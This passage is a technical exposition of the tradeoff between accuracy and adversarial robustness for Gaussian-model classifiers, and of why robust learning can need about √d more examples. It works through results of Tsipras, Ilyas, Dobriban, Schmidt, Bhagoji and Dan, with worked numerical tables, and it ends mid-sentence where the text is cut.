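
For other covariances and norms, the most accurate weights are Σ⁻¹μ and the most robust weights are Σ⁻¹(μ − z), where z is the adversary's shift that brings the class means closest together in noise units. These weights point in the same direction only if z lies along μ, so that the attack moves each class mean straight towards the origin. If the classes are equally frequent, one classifier can be both the most accurate and the most robust only in this case.

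### Unequal class frequencies

Suppose that a share π of inputs has the label +1, the noise is isotropic and the budget is in ℓ2. Only an input's position along the class mean, t = μ·x/‖μ‖₂, then matters. With m = ‖μ‖₂, this position is normal with mean +m or −m and standard deviation σ. A rule that predicts +1 when t > c has standard error

πΦ( (c − m)/σ ) + (1 − π)Φ( −(c + m)/σ ).

Raising c adds errors on class +1 and removes errors on class −1. At the best boundary, these two effects cancel, which gives

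c = σ² ln((1 − π)/π) / (2m).

If class +1 is more common, the logarithm is negative and the boundary lies closer to −μ, the mean of the less common class.

An adversary can move t by ε in either direction. It can make the rule misclassify an input of class +1 if t ≤ c + ε, and an input of class −1 if t > c − ε. This changes the error in the same way as replacing m with m − ε, so the most robust boundary is

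c = σ² ln((1 − π)/π) / (2(m − ε)).

The denominator is smaller than before, so the boundary moves further towards the smaller class's mean. Dobriban and colleagues, who derive this rule, describe the effect as an amplified class imbalance. Because the attack brings the classes closer together, the input gives less information about the class, and the best rule relies more on the class frequencies.

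For example, let m = 2, σ = 1 and ε = 1, with class shares of 0.9 and 0.1. The most accurate boundary is at −0.55 and the most robust one is at −1.10. The table also includes a boundary between them.

| Boundary | Standard error | Robust error | Standard error, rare class | Robust error, rare class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.55 | 1.2% | 8.7% | 7.3% | 33% |
| −0.80 | 1.4% | 7.4% | 12% | 42% |
| −1.10 | 1.9% | 7.0% | 18% | 54% |

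Moving the boundary from −0.55 to −1.10 reduces accuracy only on the rare class. The common class's robust error falls from 6.1% to 1.8%, but the rule then misclassifies more than half of the rare class under attack. A boundary at −0.80 gives about three quarters of the reduction in robust error with about a quarter of the increase in standard error, because each error changes slowly near its minimum.

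The most robust rule's boundary reaches the rare class's mean at a budget of about 1.45. With larger budgets, the rule misclassifies most rare inputs even without an attack, and as the budget approaches 2, it gives almost every input the common label.

Adding random noise to the data before choosing the most accurate rule has the same effect on the boundary if the noise has variance σ²ε/(m − ε), which is 1 in the example. Dobriban and colleagues give a larger variance, σ²(m²/(m − ε)² − 1), which is 3 in the example. That variance makes the noisy classes as hard to separate as the attacked ones, but it puts the boundary at −2.2 instead of −1.1.

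### Many weak coordinates

Suppose the classes are again equally frequent and the noise is isotropic, but the adversary has an ℓ∞ budget of ε. The best attack moves each coordinate of the class mean towards zero by up to ε. This changes the mean's direction unless all its non-zero coordinates have the same absolute value, so accuracy and robustness usually conflict.

When d = 50, σ = 1, ε = 0.1 and μ = (2.1, 0.1, …, 0.1), the most accurate rule has weights w = μ and uses every coordinate. Soft-thresholding μ leaves (2, 0, …, 0), so the most robust rule uses only the first coordinate. Switching to the robust rule raises the standard error from 1.3% to 1.8% but lowers the robust error from 2.9% to 2.3%.

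The gap widens as the number of weak coordinates grows. With weights w = μ, each weak coordinate adds 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 to the average score, but the adversary can remove exactly that amount, leaving only the coordinate's noise. With k weak coordinates, the standard error is Φ(−√(4.41 + 0.01k)), which falls towards 0 as k grows, while the robust error is Φ(−4.2/√(4.41 + 0.01k)), which rises towards 1/2.

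| Weak coordinates | Standard error, all coordinates | Robust error, all coordinates | Standard error, first only | Robust error, first only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49 | 1.3% | 2.9% | 1.8% | 2.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.007% | 13% | 1.8% | 2.3% |
| 10,000 | practically 0 | 34% | 1.8% | 2.3% |

The ratio ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ measures how vulnerable a linear classifier is to an ℓ∞ attack, because the adversary can lower the score by ε‖w‖₁ while the noise in the score has standard deviation σ‖w‖₂. It ranges from 1, when only one weight is nonzero, to √d, when all weights have equal magnitude. In *Adversarially Robust Low Dimensional Representations* (2019), Awasthi, Chatziafratis and colleagues limit the same ratio when they look for a direction that summarises a dataset and changes little under ℓ∞ attacks.

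The adversary in the 50-coordinate example can only cancel the weak coordinates, but with a budget of twice their mean it could reverse them. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) uses this to build a model with a much sharper conflict between accuracy and robustness. The first coordinate equals the label y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each of the other d coordinates is normal with mean ηy and variance 1. The adversary has an ℓ∞ budget of at least 2η but less than 1, the amount it would need to erase the first coordinate.

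When d = 10,000, η = 0.03, p = 0.95 and ε = 0.06, a rule that averages the weak coordinates has an error of Φ(−3), or 0.13%, without an attack. The adversary can shift each weak coordinate by 0.06 against the label, which changes their means from 0.03y to −0.03y and raises the rule's error to 99.87%. A rule that uses only the first coordinate has an error of 5% with or without the attack.

Tsipras and colleagues prove that this conflict applies to every classifier, linear or not. If a classifier's standard error is at most δ, its robust accuracy is at most pδ/(1 − p).

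Consider an input of class +1 whose first coordinate is correct. After the attack, its weak coordinates look like those of class −1, so it is indistinguishable from a clean input of class −1 whose first coordinate is wrong. A classifier that labels the attacked input correctly must therefore mislabel the clean one. Attacked inputs of this kind make up a share p of class +1, and the matching clean inputs make up a share 1 − p of class −1, so the classifier gains at most p/(1 − p) correct answers under attack for each mistake on clean data. For inputs whose first coordinate is wrong, the ratio is even lower.

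For p = 0.95, a classifier's robust accuracy is at most 19 times its standard error rate. A classifier with 99% standard accuracy therefore has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% standard accuracy has at most 76%. At 95% standard accuracy the bound is 95%, which a classifier using only the first coordinate achieves.

### Directions with little noise

Accuracy and robustness to ℓ2 perturbations can also conflict when the classes are equally frequent, if the noise is larger in some directions than in others. The most accurate rule puts large weights on low-noise coordinates, which an ℓ2 adversary can exploit.

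In the earlier example with means of 2 and 0.5 and variances of 1 and 0.01, the most robust weights cut the robust error from 86% to 6.6% but raise the standard error from about 4 in 100 million to 0.67%.

Low noise alone does not create a conflict between accuracy and robustness. If the whole class mean μ lies in directions with the same variance, the best attack points along μ, and the same weights minimize both standard and robust error. In the example, if the first coordinate's mean were 0, both rules would use only the second coordinate. An adversary with a budget of 0.5 could erase that coordinate's signal, but no other rule would be more robust.

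*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) studies low-noise directions with a different training objective. The learner fits a mean and a covariance by maximum likelihood, then assigns each input to the class whose fitted Gaussian makes it more probable. The adversary perturbs each input, within an ℓ2 budget, to make it as improbable as possible under the Gaussian of its own class. This objective differs from causing misclassification because it may push an input away from the decision boundary.

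For small budgets, they find that the learner still recovers the true mean but overestimates the variances. In a direction with true variance s, the fitted variance is

s/2 + 1/k + √(s/k + s²/4),

where k is of order 1/√ε. (The theorem is for a slightly relaxed version of the problem, which approaches the original as the dimension grows.) The formula adds at least 1/k and at most 2/k to every variance. The weights that minimise the robust error come from adding the same number τ to every variance, so the two objectives have a similar effect. Both increase a tiny variance many times over and barely change a large one, which reduces the classifier's reliance on low-noise directions.

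Ilyas and colleagues also calculate how much an attack raises the loss of a model fitted to clean data. In this calculation, the adversary has no fixed budget but pays a price for larger perturbations, set by a constant C. The rise in loss is proportional to the sum, over all directions, of

(Cs/(Cs − 1))² − 1,

where s is the variance in that direction. For C = 2, two directions with variance 1 give a total of 6, while variances of 1.4 and 0.6 give 36. For a given total variance, the sum is smallest when the noise is isotropic.

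### Could a nonlinear classifier avoid the conflict?

When two Gaussian classes share a covariance matrix, nonlinear classifiers face the same conflict as linear ones. The shift argument for equally frequent classes extends to unequal ones. Once the adversary has shifted the class means to ±(μ − z), the ordinary Bayes rule for the shifted data predicts +1 when

w·x > ½ ln((1 − π)/π), with w = Σ⁻¹(μ − z).

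No allowed perturbation changes the score w·x by more than the shift does, so the rule's robust error equals its error on the shifted data. No classifier has a lower error on that data. The rule therefore has the lowest robust error of any classifier, for any shared covariance and any norm, as long as the perturbation budget is too small to merge the two means.

Any other classifier with the same robust error would also have to be a Bayes rule for the shifted data, so it would agree with this rule except on a set of inputs with probability zero. So whenever this rule differs from the most accurate one, no classifier minimises both robust and standard error. The two rules always differ when the classes are unequal, because the boundary moves even if its direction stays the same.

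The shift argument removes restrictions from some of the theorems of Dobriban and colleagues. Their result for isotropic noise and ℓ2 attacks already covers all classifiers. For ℓ∞ attacks, they prove optimality among all classifiers only when the mean has a single non-zero coordinate, and otherwise only among linear classifiers. Their result for a general covariance requires the mean to lie in the directions with the smallest variance. (Its formula for the boundary uses the square root of that variance where it should use the variance.)

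However, for ℓ2 attacks on isotropic noise, they use the isoperimetric inequality to prove a result that the shift argument does not. Given any classifier, they construct a linear rule with weights μ whose standard error is no higher and whose robust error is no higher for any budget below ‖μ‖₂. Sliding the boundary from −0.55 to −1.10 in the example with unequal classes therefore produces every optimal tradeoff between the two errors, and neither a deep network nor unlimited data can improve on these tradeoffs.

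They also ask whether a classifier can be nearly optimal without being nearly linear. For one-dimensional data, they prove that if a classifier's robust error is close to the ordinary Bayes error, its decision regions must be close to half-lines. This condition is hard to meet because an attack usually raises even the lowest possible robust error well above the ordinary Bayes error.

### Three classes

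With three classes, the most robust rule sometimes never predicts the middle class, as in the earlier example on a line. A tiny change in the class frequencies can then make the most robust rule predict that class. Suppose the classes have means −2, 0 and 2 and unit variance, the two outer classes are equally frequent, and the budget is 0.5. A natural rule predicts the middle class when x lies between −c and c, and the nearer outer class otherwise.

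If an interval is narrower than 1, which is twice the budget, an adversary can push any middle-class input out of it, so removing the interval would lower the robust error. The best interval is therefore either empty or wider than 1, and the rule must jump from one to the other.

When the interval is worth keeping, Dobriban and colleagues show that its edge is at

c = D/2 + ln(π₀/π₁)/(D − 2ε),

where D is the distance between neighbouring means, π₀ is the middle class's share and π₁ is the share of each outer class. Each edge is the most robust boundary between the middle class and one outer class.

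In the example, the rule should ignore the middle class until its share reaches about 37.9%, at which point the best interval jumps to (−1.2, 1.2). Without an adversary, the interval first appears at a share of about 6% and widens continuously.

At the switching point, both rules have a robust error of 42%. The rule with a middle interval has a standard error of 22%, which is about the lowest possible, while the rule without one has a standard error of 39%. Just below the switching point, choosing the slightly more robust rule therefore lowers accuracy by 17 percentage points.

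Under an ℓ∞ budget, the weights can jump as well. The best linear weights come from soft-thresholding the mean, at ε if the classifier ignores the middle class and at 2ε if it keeps it. The threshold doubles because the adversary can still move two neighbouring classes towards each other by a total of 2ε, but their means are only half as far apart as those of the outer classes.

Less is known about nonlinear rules here than with two classes. For ℓ2 attacks, Dobriban and colleagues prove that the interval rule is best among classifiers that either never predict the middle class or keep the regions for the two outer classes more than 2ε apart. This family includes many nonlinear classifiers. They prove that the rule is best among all classifiers only when the middle class is rare, which in the example means a share of up to 14%. They conjecture that it is always best when the three means lie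 on a line.

The shift argument fails because the worst attack on the middle class is not a single shift. The adversary has to push some of its inputs to the left and others to the right. With means of −1, 0 and 1, equal shares and a budget of 0.3, the best interval rule ignores the middle class and has a robust error of 49.5%. Shifting the class means can never prove a lower bound above 49.1%. (The paper compares this bound with 56%, the error of the best rule that keeps all three classes, but its conclusion still holds.)

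The isoperimetric proof also runs into difficulty. Dobriban and colleagues construct a nonlinear classifier whose robust errors on the three classes no single interval rule can match. This does not disprove the conjecture, because the classifier's overall robust error is much higher than that of the best interval rule.

### Is the conflict built into the model?

One objection to these results is that the conflict between accuracy and robustness follows from the choice of distribution. Tsipras and colleagues acknowledge that their model implicitly assumes no classifier is both very accurate and very robust. If p were 1 instead of 0.95, the first coordinate alone would classify every input correctly, with or without an attack.

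Ilyas and colleagues also build a conflict between accuracy and robustness into their model, but they use directions with little noise and an ℓ2 budget, while Tsipras and colleagues use many weak coordinates and an ℓ∞ budget. In both models, the robust part of the signal is not enough to identify the class with certainty. The same is true of every two-class Gaussian model, because the classes always overlap.

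The most robust classifier's standard error is at most its robust error, so for any distribution, choosing it over the most accurate classifier lowers accuracy by at most the robust Bayes error. A large unavoidable loss of accuracy is therefore possible only where every classifier has a large robust error.

People seem to recognise objects accurately without being fooled by small changes to an image, which suggests that a classifier could be both accurate and robust. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people are less accurate than machine-learning models on some benchmarks, possibly because the models use brittle features that people ignore. They add that even if a perfect classifier exists, current models may get some of their accuracy from such features and would lose that accuracy under robust training.

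Standard training can produce a non-robust classifier even when the data distribution doesn't require giving up accuracy for robustness. Ilyas and colleagues describe such a distribution, which is different from their Gaussian model. Many classifiers are perfectly accurate on it, and standard training finds one that is not robust, while robust training finds one that is both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust.

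Ilyas et al. (2019) also provide evidence that images contain useful but brittle features. They altered CIFAR-10 images slightly so that an ordinary network assigned them to a different class, then relabelled them with that class. To a person, almost every label looked wrong. Yet a new network trained only on these images classified 63.3% of ordinary test images correctly when the new classes were chosen at random, compared with 10% for guessing. When each original class was always relabelled as the same wrong class, so that relying on the visible content would give the wrong answer, accuracy was still 43.7%.

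These results support the models' assumption that small perturbations can carry real information about the class. They do not show that robust features are insufficient on their own, which is the assumption (p < 1) that makes the conflict between accuracy and robustness unavoidable.

Tsipras and colleagues looked for a similar pattern in linear classifiers trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The standard classifier gave weight even to pixels weakly correlated with the label, while the robust one gave no weight to pixels whose correlation fell below a threshold, much as soft-thresholding would. Training a standard classifier only on the strongly correlated pixels also made it more robust. Adding more weakly correlated pixels then improved its accuracy but reduced its robustness.

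They also varied the number of training examples for neural networks. With few examples, adversarial training sometimes improved standard accuracy, especially on MNIST. With more examples, the benefit shrank, and eventually the adversarially trained networks became less accurate than the ordinary ones. This suggests that a shortage of data is not the only cause of the loss, but it does not show whether the loss comes from a conflict between accuracy and robustness in the images or from a limitation of the networks or the training method.

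## Why can robust learning need about √d times more examples?

A learner that estimates μ from a few examples gets every coordinate of its weights slightly wrong. The effects of these errors mostly cancel on ordinary inputs, but an ℓ∞ adversary can make them add up. Robustness therefore requires a much better estimate of μ than accuracy does. This explains the gap of about √d that Schmidt and colleagues found between the two sample complexities.

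### The theorems and their conditions

All the theorems assume isotropic noise and two equally frequent classes. The two upper bounds also assume that ‖μ‖₂ = √d, which holds, for example, when every coordinate of μ is +1 or −1, and that σ is at most a small constant times d^(1/4). The learner averages the products yᵢxᵢ and uses the average as the weights of a linear classifier.

Trained on one example, this classifier has a standard error of at most 1%, with high probability over the draw of the example. One example is also enough for a robust error of at most 1% if the ℓ∞ budget ε is at most ¼d^(−1/4). For larger budgets, up to ¼, a constant times ε²√d examples is enough. Schmidt and colleagues give explicit constants for the robust bound, which holds when σ ≤ d^(1/4)/32 and n ≥ 64ε²√d.

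The lower bound applies to every learning algorithm, including those that produce nonlinear classifiers. Each coordinate of μ is an independent standard normal draw, so the length of μ is close to √d, and the noise level σ is a constant times d^(1/4). If n is below a constant times ε²√d/log d, the expected robust error is at least (1 − 1/d)/2. A classifier that always predicts the same label has a robust error of 1/2, so no algorithm does appreciably better than that below this sample size.

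"Expected" here means averaged over μ as well as over the data. Every algorithm therefore does this badly for at least one μ, but that μ can differ between algorithms. For example, an algorithm that ignores its data and always outputs the best weights for one fixed vector does very well when that vector is the true mean. A learner with reliable prior knowledge of μ can therefore need fewer examples than the theorem's bound.

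### Splitting the average into signal and estimation noise

The average of n products yᵢxᵢ equals μ + e, where the coordinates of the estimation noise e are independent normal variables with mean 0 and standard deviation s = σ/√n. The length of e is about s√d. With one example and σ = 5, e is about five times as long as μ, so the weights consist mostly of noise.

To see why the classifier can still be accurate, take a new input and multiply it by its label, which gives μ + σg, where g is fresh standard normal noise. Its score is

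(μ + e)·(μ + σg) = μ·μ + e·μ + σμ·g + σe·g.

The first term, the signal, is d. Each of the others is a sum of d products with random signs, which mostly cancel, so its typical size grows only as √d for fixed σ and n. When s is large, the largest of these is σe·g, with a typical size of σs√d = σ²√(d/n). The signal is much larger than this when σ² is small compared with √(dn). For n = 1, σ must be small compared with d^(1/4), which is why the theorems use that noise level.

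For large d, the weights μ + e have length close to √(d(1 + s²)), and their product with μ is close to d. The formula for linear classifiers then gives

standard error ≈ Φ( −√d / (σ√(1 + s²)) ).

An ℓ∞ adversary can lower the score by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the weights. Absolute values don't cancel. When s is large, their average is about 0.8s, so the adversary can remove about 0.8εsd, which grows in proportion to d just as the signal does. The signal survives only if 0.8εs < 1, or equivalently

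n > 0.64ε²σ².

If σ is a constant times d^(1/4), the right side is of order ε²√d. One example is enough for very small budgets because the condition holds with n = 1 when ε is below about 1/σ, which is of order d^(−1/4).

This calculation assumes that the weights are mostly noise. A cruder bound covers every mean of length √d, however the signal is distributed among the coordinates. The sum of the absolute values of d weights is at most √d times their Euclidean length, so

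robust error ≤ Φ( −(√d/σ) · (1/√(1 + s²) − ε) ),

up to small random fluctuations. The bound falls below 1% once 1/√(1 + s²) exceeds ε + 2.33σ/√d. For large d the last term is negligible, and the condition becomes n > σ²ε²/(1 − ε²), which is again of order ε²√d.

### An example with 10,000 coordinates

Let d = 10,000, σ = 5 and ε = 0.5, and let every coordinate of μ be +1 or −1. The average score of a new input is about 10,000 regardless of the number of training examples. The table shows how much the adversary can subtract from the score, and the standard deviation of the score across new inputs.

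| Examples | Noise in each weight | Adversary subtracts | Standard deviation | Standard error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 20,300 | 2,550 | 0.004% | over 99.99% |
| 4 | 2.5 | 10,800 | 1,350 | practically 0 | 71% |
| 8 | 1.8 | 8,200 | 1,020 | practically 0 | 3.4% |
| 16 | 1.25 | 6,500 | 800 | practically 0 | 0.0006% |
| μ known | 0 | 5,000 | 500 | practically 0 | practically 0 |

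These are typical values. The particular training examples matter somewhat: with four, the robust error is usually between 65% and 77%.

With one example, the classifier mislabels about 4 in 100,000 clean inputs, but the adversary can fool it on almost every input. If the learner knew μ, the adversary could subtract only 5,000 from the score. The other 15,300 it can subtract comes from noise in the learned weights. Going from one example to sixteen divides the noise in each weight by four, which is enough to leave a safe margin.

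The noise in this example exceeds the limit set by Schmidt and colleagues, σ ≤ d^(1/4)/32, which is 0.31 for d = 10,000. With noise that low, one example is enough to give a robust classifier. At the limit, with ε = ¼, averaging needs more than one example only once d reaches about 600 million. The theorem correctly describes how the number of examples needed grows with d, but its constants are not a guide to how many a particular problem needs.

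### Why no algorithm can avoid the problem

The calculation so far applies only to a learner that averages. The lower bound for all learners comes from applying the shift argument from the known-distribution case to what the learner knows about μ instead of to μ itself.

The proof starts by changing the order of the random draws. Normally μ comes first, then the training examples, then a new input. Drawing the training examples first and then μ from its posterior distribution gives the same joint distribution. The classifier depends only on the training examples, so in this order it is fixed before μ and the new input are drawn.

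Under the Gaussian prior, the posterior mean m is n/(n + σ²) times the average of the yᵢxᵢ, and a new input with label y has the distribution

N( ym, (σ² + σ²/(n + σ²))I ).

The learner therefore faces another two-class Gaussian problem, with the known mean m in place of the unknown μ.

Now suppose every coordinate of m is at most ε in absolute value. The adversary can then subtract m from every input of class +1 and add m to every input of class −1. This gives both classes the same distribution, centred at the origin, so no classifier has a robust error below 1/2.

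It remains to find how often all the coordinates of m are this small. Before the learner sees any data, each coordinate of m is normal with mean 0 and variance n/(n + σ²). So

expected robust error ≥ ½ · P( √(n/(n + σ²)) · max|vᵢ| ≤ ε ),

where v₁, …, v_d are independent standard normal draws. The largest of them in absolute value is typically about √(2 log d), and with probability at least 1 − 1/d it is below 2√(2 log d). All the coordinates of m are then within the budget if

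n ≤ ε²σ² / (8 log d).

Setting σ to a constant times d^(1/4) gives the theorem.

The adversary only has to erase what the learner can infer about the mean from the training examples. The true mean has coordinates of typical size 1, which are far too large for an adversary with a budget of ¼ to erase. But after a small number n of examples, the learner's estimate of the mean has coordinates of typical size √n/σ. The evidence in each coordinate is weak, and the learner is accurate on clean inputs only because it combines the evidence from all d coordinates.

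### Why the same perturbation works against every learner

The attack in the proof adds −m to every new input labelled +1 and m to every new input labelled −1. The adversary can calculate m from the training examples without knowing μ, the learning algorithm or the classifier. On average over the means consistent with those examples, the attack would reduce a linear classifier, a neural network and a nearest-neighbour rule trained on them to guessing.

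Adversarial examples made for one neural network often fool others too, a property called transferability. Schmidt and colleagues point out that their data model reproduces this. On this account, an attack can transfer between two classifiers with entirely different architectures because both rely on the same limited evidence.

However, the proof assumes that the models share their training examples. Suppose that, in the worked example, two learners each train on a single example, drawn separately. The worst perturbation for the first classifier lowers that classifier's average score by 20,300 but the second's by only about 800, and the second's error rises from 0.004% to about 0.015%. The perturbation mostly exploits the first learner's estimation noise, which is independent of the second's.

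When each estimate uses its own sixteen examples, the two are more alike, and the worst perturbation for one classifier subtracts 6,500 from its own score and 2,900 from the other's. In this model, attacks transfer between separately trained classifiers to the extent that their weights are similar, and the weights become more similar as the training sets grow.

Schmidt and colleagues also apply the proof to changes in the data distribution. Because the attack moves every input in a class by the same vector, it has the same effect as moving the class mean. So the lower bound still holds if the adversary can only shift μ, by up to ε in each coordinate, between training and testing.

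They leave open whether an accurate classifier must sometimes have a robust error close to 1, rather than 1/2. The averaging classifier's robust error is close to 1 in the case with one training example. But a learner can always get 1/2 by giving a constant answer, so a general theorem would have to exclude classifiers that give up accuracy.

### The best possible learner

The lower bound of Schmidt and colleagues counts errors only when the adversary can erase m completely. If even one coordinate of m exceeds ε, the proof sets the error to zero, although that coordinate may help the learner little. Bhagoji and colleagues instead compute the lowest error exactly. Given the training examples, the learner faces a Gaussian problem with a known mean, so the formula for the robust Bayes error applies. Averaging the result over the possible training sets gives the lowest expected robust error of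 any learner, for every n.

For an ℓ∞ budget, the optimal learner soft-thresholds m at ε and uses the result as its weights. Its expected robust error is the average of

Φ( −‖m − z‖₂ / √(σ² + σ²/(n + σ²)) ),

where m − z is the soft-thresholded m. (Bhagoji and colleagues leave out the term σ²/(n + σ²), which represents the remaining uncertainty about μ. With σ = 5, it adds less than 4% to the variance.)

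The two lower bounds differ greatly when d = 10,000, σ = 5 and ε = 0.5. After one example, the coordinates of m have a standard deviation of 0.2, and about 108 of the 10,000 exceed 0.5 in absolute value, so the adversary can't erase m completely. The bound of Schmidt and colleagues is therefore practically zero. But the signal left in those coordinates is so weak that the best possible learner has an expected robust error of 43%.

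The next table compares this optimum with plain averaging when the coordinates of μ are standard normal.

| Examples | Robust error, averaging | Robust error, best learner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | over 99.99% | 43% |
| 2 | 99% | 23% |
| 4 | 71% | 2.9% |
| 8 | 3% | 0.01% |

Four examples contain enough information to learn a fairly robust classifier, but averaging them uses that information poorly. With n = 4, soft-thresholding m at 0.5 is equivalent to soft-thresholding the average at about 3.6. This discards about 82% of the coordinates, including most of those where the average is mainly noise. The same rule also lowers the robust error with four examples from 71% to about 8% when every coordinate of μ is +1 or −1, even though the prior is wrong in that case.

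The upper and lower bounds of Schmidt and colleagues differ by a factor of log d, apart from constants. Bhagoji and colleagues say that their exact formula closes this gap, but do not state the resulting rate. Dan and colleagues describe the result as a slight improvement. For a constant ε, the rate follows from the formula. Let t be ε divided by the standard deviation of the coordinates of m, so that n is about ε²σ²/t². The share of coordinates that survive soft-thresholding shrinks roughly as e^(−t²/2). To be useful, the surviving signal must have squared length of order σ², which is of order √d. Ignoring powers of t, this requires d·e^(−t²/2) to be of order √d, so t² is about log d.

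The best learner therefore needs on the order of ε²√d/log d examples. Under the Gaussian prior, the lower bound has the right order, and plain averaging uses more examples than necessary by a factor of order log d. So the gap between standard and robust learning is slightly smaller than √d but grows almost as fast.

### What changes under ℓ2 attacks

A Euclidean budget that stays constant as d grows has almost no effect in this setting. An ℓ2 adversary can lower the score by ε times the Euclidean length of the weights, so the averaging classifier has

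robust error ≈ Φ( −(√d/√(1 + s²) − ε) / σ ).

In the case with one training example, √d/√(1 + s²) is 19.6. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5 reduces it to 19.1, which raises the error only from 0.004% to 0.007%.

This comparison is not quite fair, because an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 allows perturbations of Euclidean length up to 0.5√d = 50. An ℓ2 adversary with a budget of 50 can make every perturbation the ℓ∞ adversary can, and many others, so it does at least as much damage. Against this ℓ2 adversary, averaging has a robust error of practically 100% with one example, 56% with eight and 0.6% with sixteen. Under the ℓ∞ budget, the error is only 3.4% with eight examples and 0.0006% with sixteen.

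In general, let the ℓ2 budget be r√d, where r is a constant between 0 and 1. Averaging starts to beat a constant classifier when 1/√(1 + s²) exceeds r, or equivalently when

n > σ²r² / (1 − r²).

The lower-bound proof gives the same threshold. The adversary can erase m when the length of m is at most r√d. For large d, that length is close to √(dn/(n + σ²)), which is within the budget when n is below σ²r²/(1 − r²). The log d factor disappears because the ℓ2 attack depends on the length of m, which barely varies, rather than on its largest coordinate. The optimal weights are proportional to m, so averaging is already the best rule. The theorem of Bhagoji and colleagues also covers this case, since it applies to any convex, symmetric set of perturbations.

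When σ is a constant times d^(1/4), the threshold is again of order √d. The gap between standard and robust learning thus extends beyond ℓ∞ attacks. It appears when the adversary can move inputs by a fixed fraction of the length of μ, which an ℓ∞ adversary can do by changing each coordinate only slightly.

### How the gap depends on the noise level

Dan and colleagues object that the setting of Schmidt and colleagues has low noise by design, which makes it hard to compare with standard results on Gaussian classification. The factor √d does depend on this choice. If ‖μ‖₂ = √d, ε is constant, and σ is well below d^(1/4), one example is enough for accuracy, and averaging needs at most about ε²σ² examples for robustness, which is of lower order than √d.

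If σ is well above d^(1/4) but still small compared with √d, standard learning also takes many examples. The score has a signal of d and noise of about σ²√(d/n), so n must be of order σ⁴/d. Robust learning by averaging takes order ε²σ² examples, which is more by a factor of order ε²d/σ². This factor shrinks as the noise grows, and it no longer increases with d when σ approaches √d. It is therefore largest when σ is of order d^(1/4), the noise level in the theorems.

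General-purpose learning bounds would not have revealed the gap. A common type of bound depends on the margin, the distance between the data and the decision boundary. It requires a number of examples proportional to the square of the data's size divided by the margin. At this noise level, inputs have a typical length of order d^(3/4) and a typical distance from the best boundary of at most order √d. The bound therefore asks for order √d examples even for standard learning, where one is enough. (The paper gives d^(1/4), which is the ratio before squaring.)

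### Can the gap be wider than √d?

Schmidt and colleagues ask whether other distributions have a wider gap, provided that a robust classifier exists. In *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data*, Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri (2020) find a gap of order d for non-Gaussian data. They consider pairs of classes that some linear classifier separates perfectly, even under attack. For any learning algorithm and any number of examples n, they construct such a distribution on which the expected robust error is at least of order d/n.

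The maximum-margin classifier places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest training points. On the same distributions, its expected standard error is of order 1/n if the width of the data is at most a constant multiple of the margin. The gap appears for every ℓp budget with p > 1, including ℓ2 and ℓ∞.

The gap for separated classes has a different cause from the gap in the Gaussian model. To be robust, the boundary must stay at least the perturbation budget away from both classes. If the space between the classes is barely wide enough for this, the learner has to locate its edges precisely, and only training points close to those edges help. If the space is wider than that, Bhattacharjee and colleagues give an algorithm whose expected robust error is of order 1/n, with no dependence on d. Gaussian classes always overlap, so neither result applies to them directly.

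## How fast does the error approach the optimum as data grow?

The √d theorems give the number of examples a learner needs to bring its robust error below 1%. Dan and colleagues instead study how quickly the robust error approaches the robust Bayes error, the lowest that any classifier can reach. They prove that the difference between the two, called the excess robust error, falls in proportion to d/n in the worst case.

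### Two different targets

A learner can meet one of these standards without meeting the other. With mean (3, 1), unit noise and an ℓ∞ budget of 1, the robust Bayes error is 2.3%, so no amount of data brings the robust error below 1%, but the excess over this optimum can still fall to zero. In the setting of Schmidt and colleagues, the robust Bayes error is practically zero when d is large, so a classifier's error can be below 1% and still be many times the optimum. They chose 1% only to keep the number of parameters in their theorems small. For any other target β, one example is enough for standard learning if σ is at most d^(1/4)/(5√(log(1/β))).

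Some papers measure the excess from a different baseline. Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, subtract the ordinary Bayes error from the robust error. Unlike the excess used by Dan and colleagues, theirs includes the error that the attack adds even for the best classifier, so it usually stays above zero when the learner knows the distribution exactly. For a mean of length 3, unit noise and an ℓ2 budget of 1, this added error is 2.3% − 0.13%, or about 2.1 percentage points.

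### The worst-case rate

Dan and colleagues consider all two-class Gaussian models, with any mean and any covariance, that have the same adversarial signal-to-noise ratio r. They ask how small a learner can make its largest excess robust error over this whole family. The answer is of order

e^(−(1/8 + o(1))r²) · d/n,

where o(1) stands for a term that vanishes as r grows and absorbs factors such as r itself. The result covers every convex, symmetric set of perturbations, including ℓ2 and ℓ∞ budgets. It requires r to stay above some positive constant, and it describes what happens as n becomes large.

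The 1/8 in the exponent comes from defining r as twice the distance from the origin to the shifted mean. The robust Bayes error is Φ(−r/2), and the normal density at r/2 is e^(−r²/8)/√(2π). The abstract of Dan and colleagues' paper on the conference website has 1/2 instead, which would be correct if r were the distance itself. But the preprint and the conference paper both define r with the factor of 2 and give 1/8, so the 1/2 is probably a slip or left over from an earlier definition.

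### The plug-in algorithm

The learner that achieves this rate estimates μ and Σ and puts the estimates into the formula for the best robust classifier.

1. Average the products yᵢxᵢ to get an estimated mean μ̂. Average the matrices xᵢxᵢᵀ and subtract μ̂μ̂ᵀ to get an estimated covariance Σ̂.
2. Find the adversary's best shift for these estimates, which is the ẑ with ‖ẑ‖ ≤ ε that makes μ̂ − ẑ as short as possible in estimated noise units.
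3. Use the weights ŵ = Σ̂⁻¹(μ̂ − ẑ).

Step 2 is a convex quadratic problem, which standard software solves efficiently. The algorithm requires the budget and the norm as inputs, but not r. It also requires more examples than coordinates, because Σ̂ has no inverse when n ≤ d. If the noise is known to be isotropic and the budget is in ℓ∞, the algorithm reduces to soft-thresholding the average at ε.

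### Why the excess is of order d/n

The proof is easiest to follow when the learner knows that Σ is the identity. Let w = μ − z be the best weights and ŵ = μ̂ − ẑ the learned ones. The robust error of ŵ is Φ(−(r/2 − δ)), where δ is how much estimation errors reduce the margin. When δ is small, the excess robust error is roughly δ times the normal density at r/2, which gives the factor e^(−r²/8).

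To bound δ, Dan and colleagues rearrange its definition into

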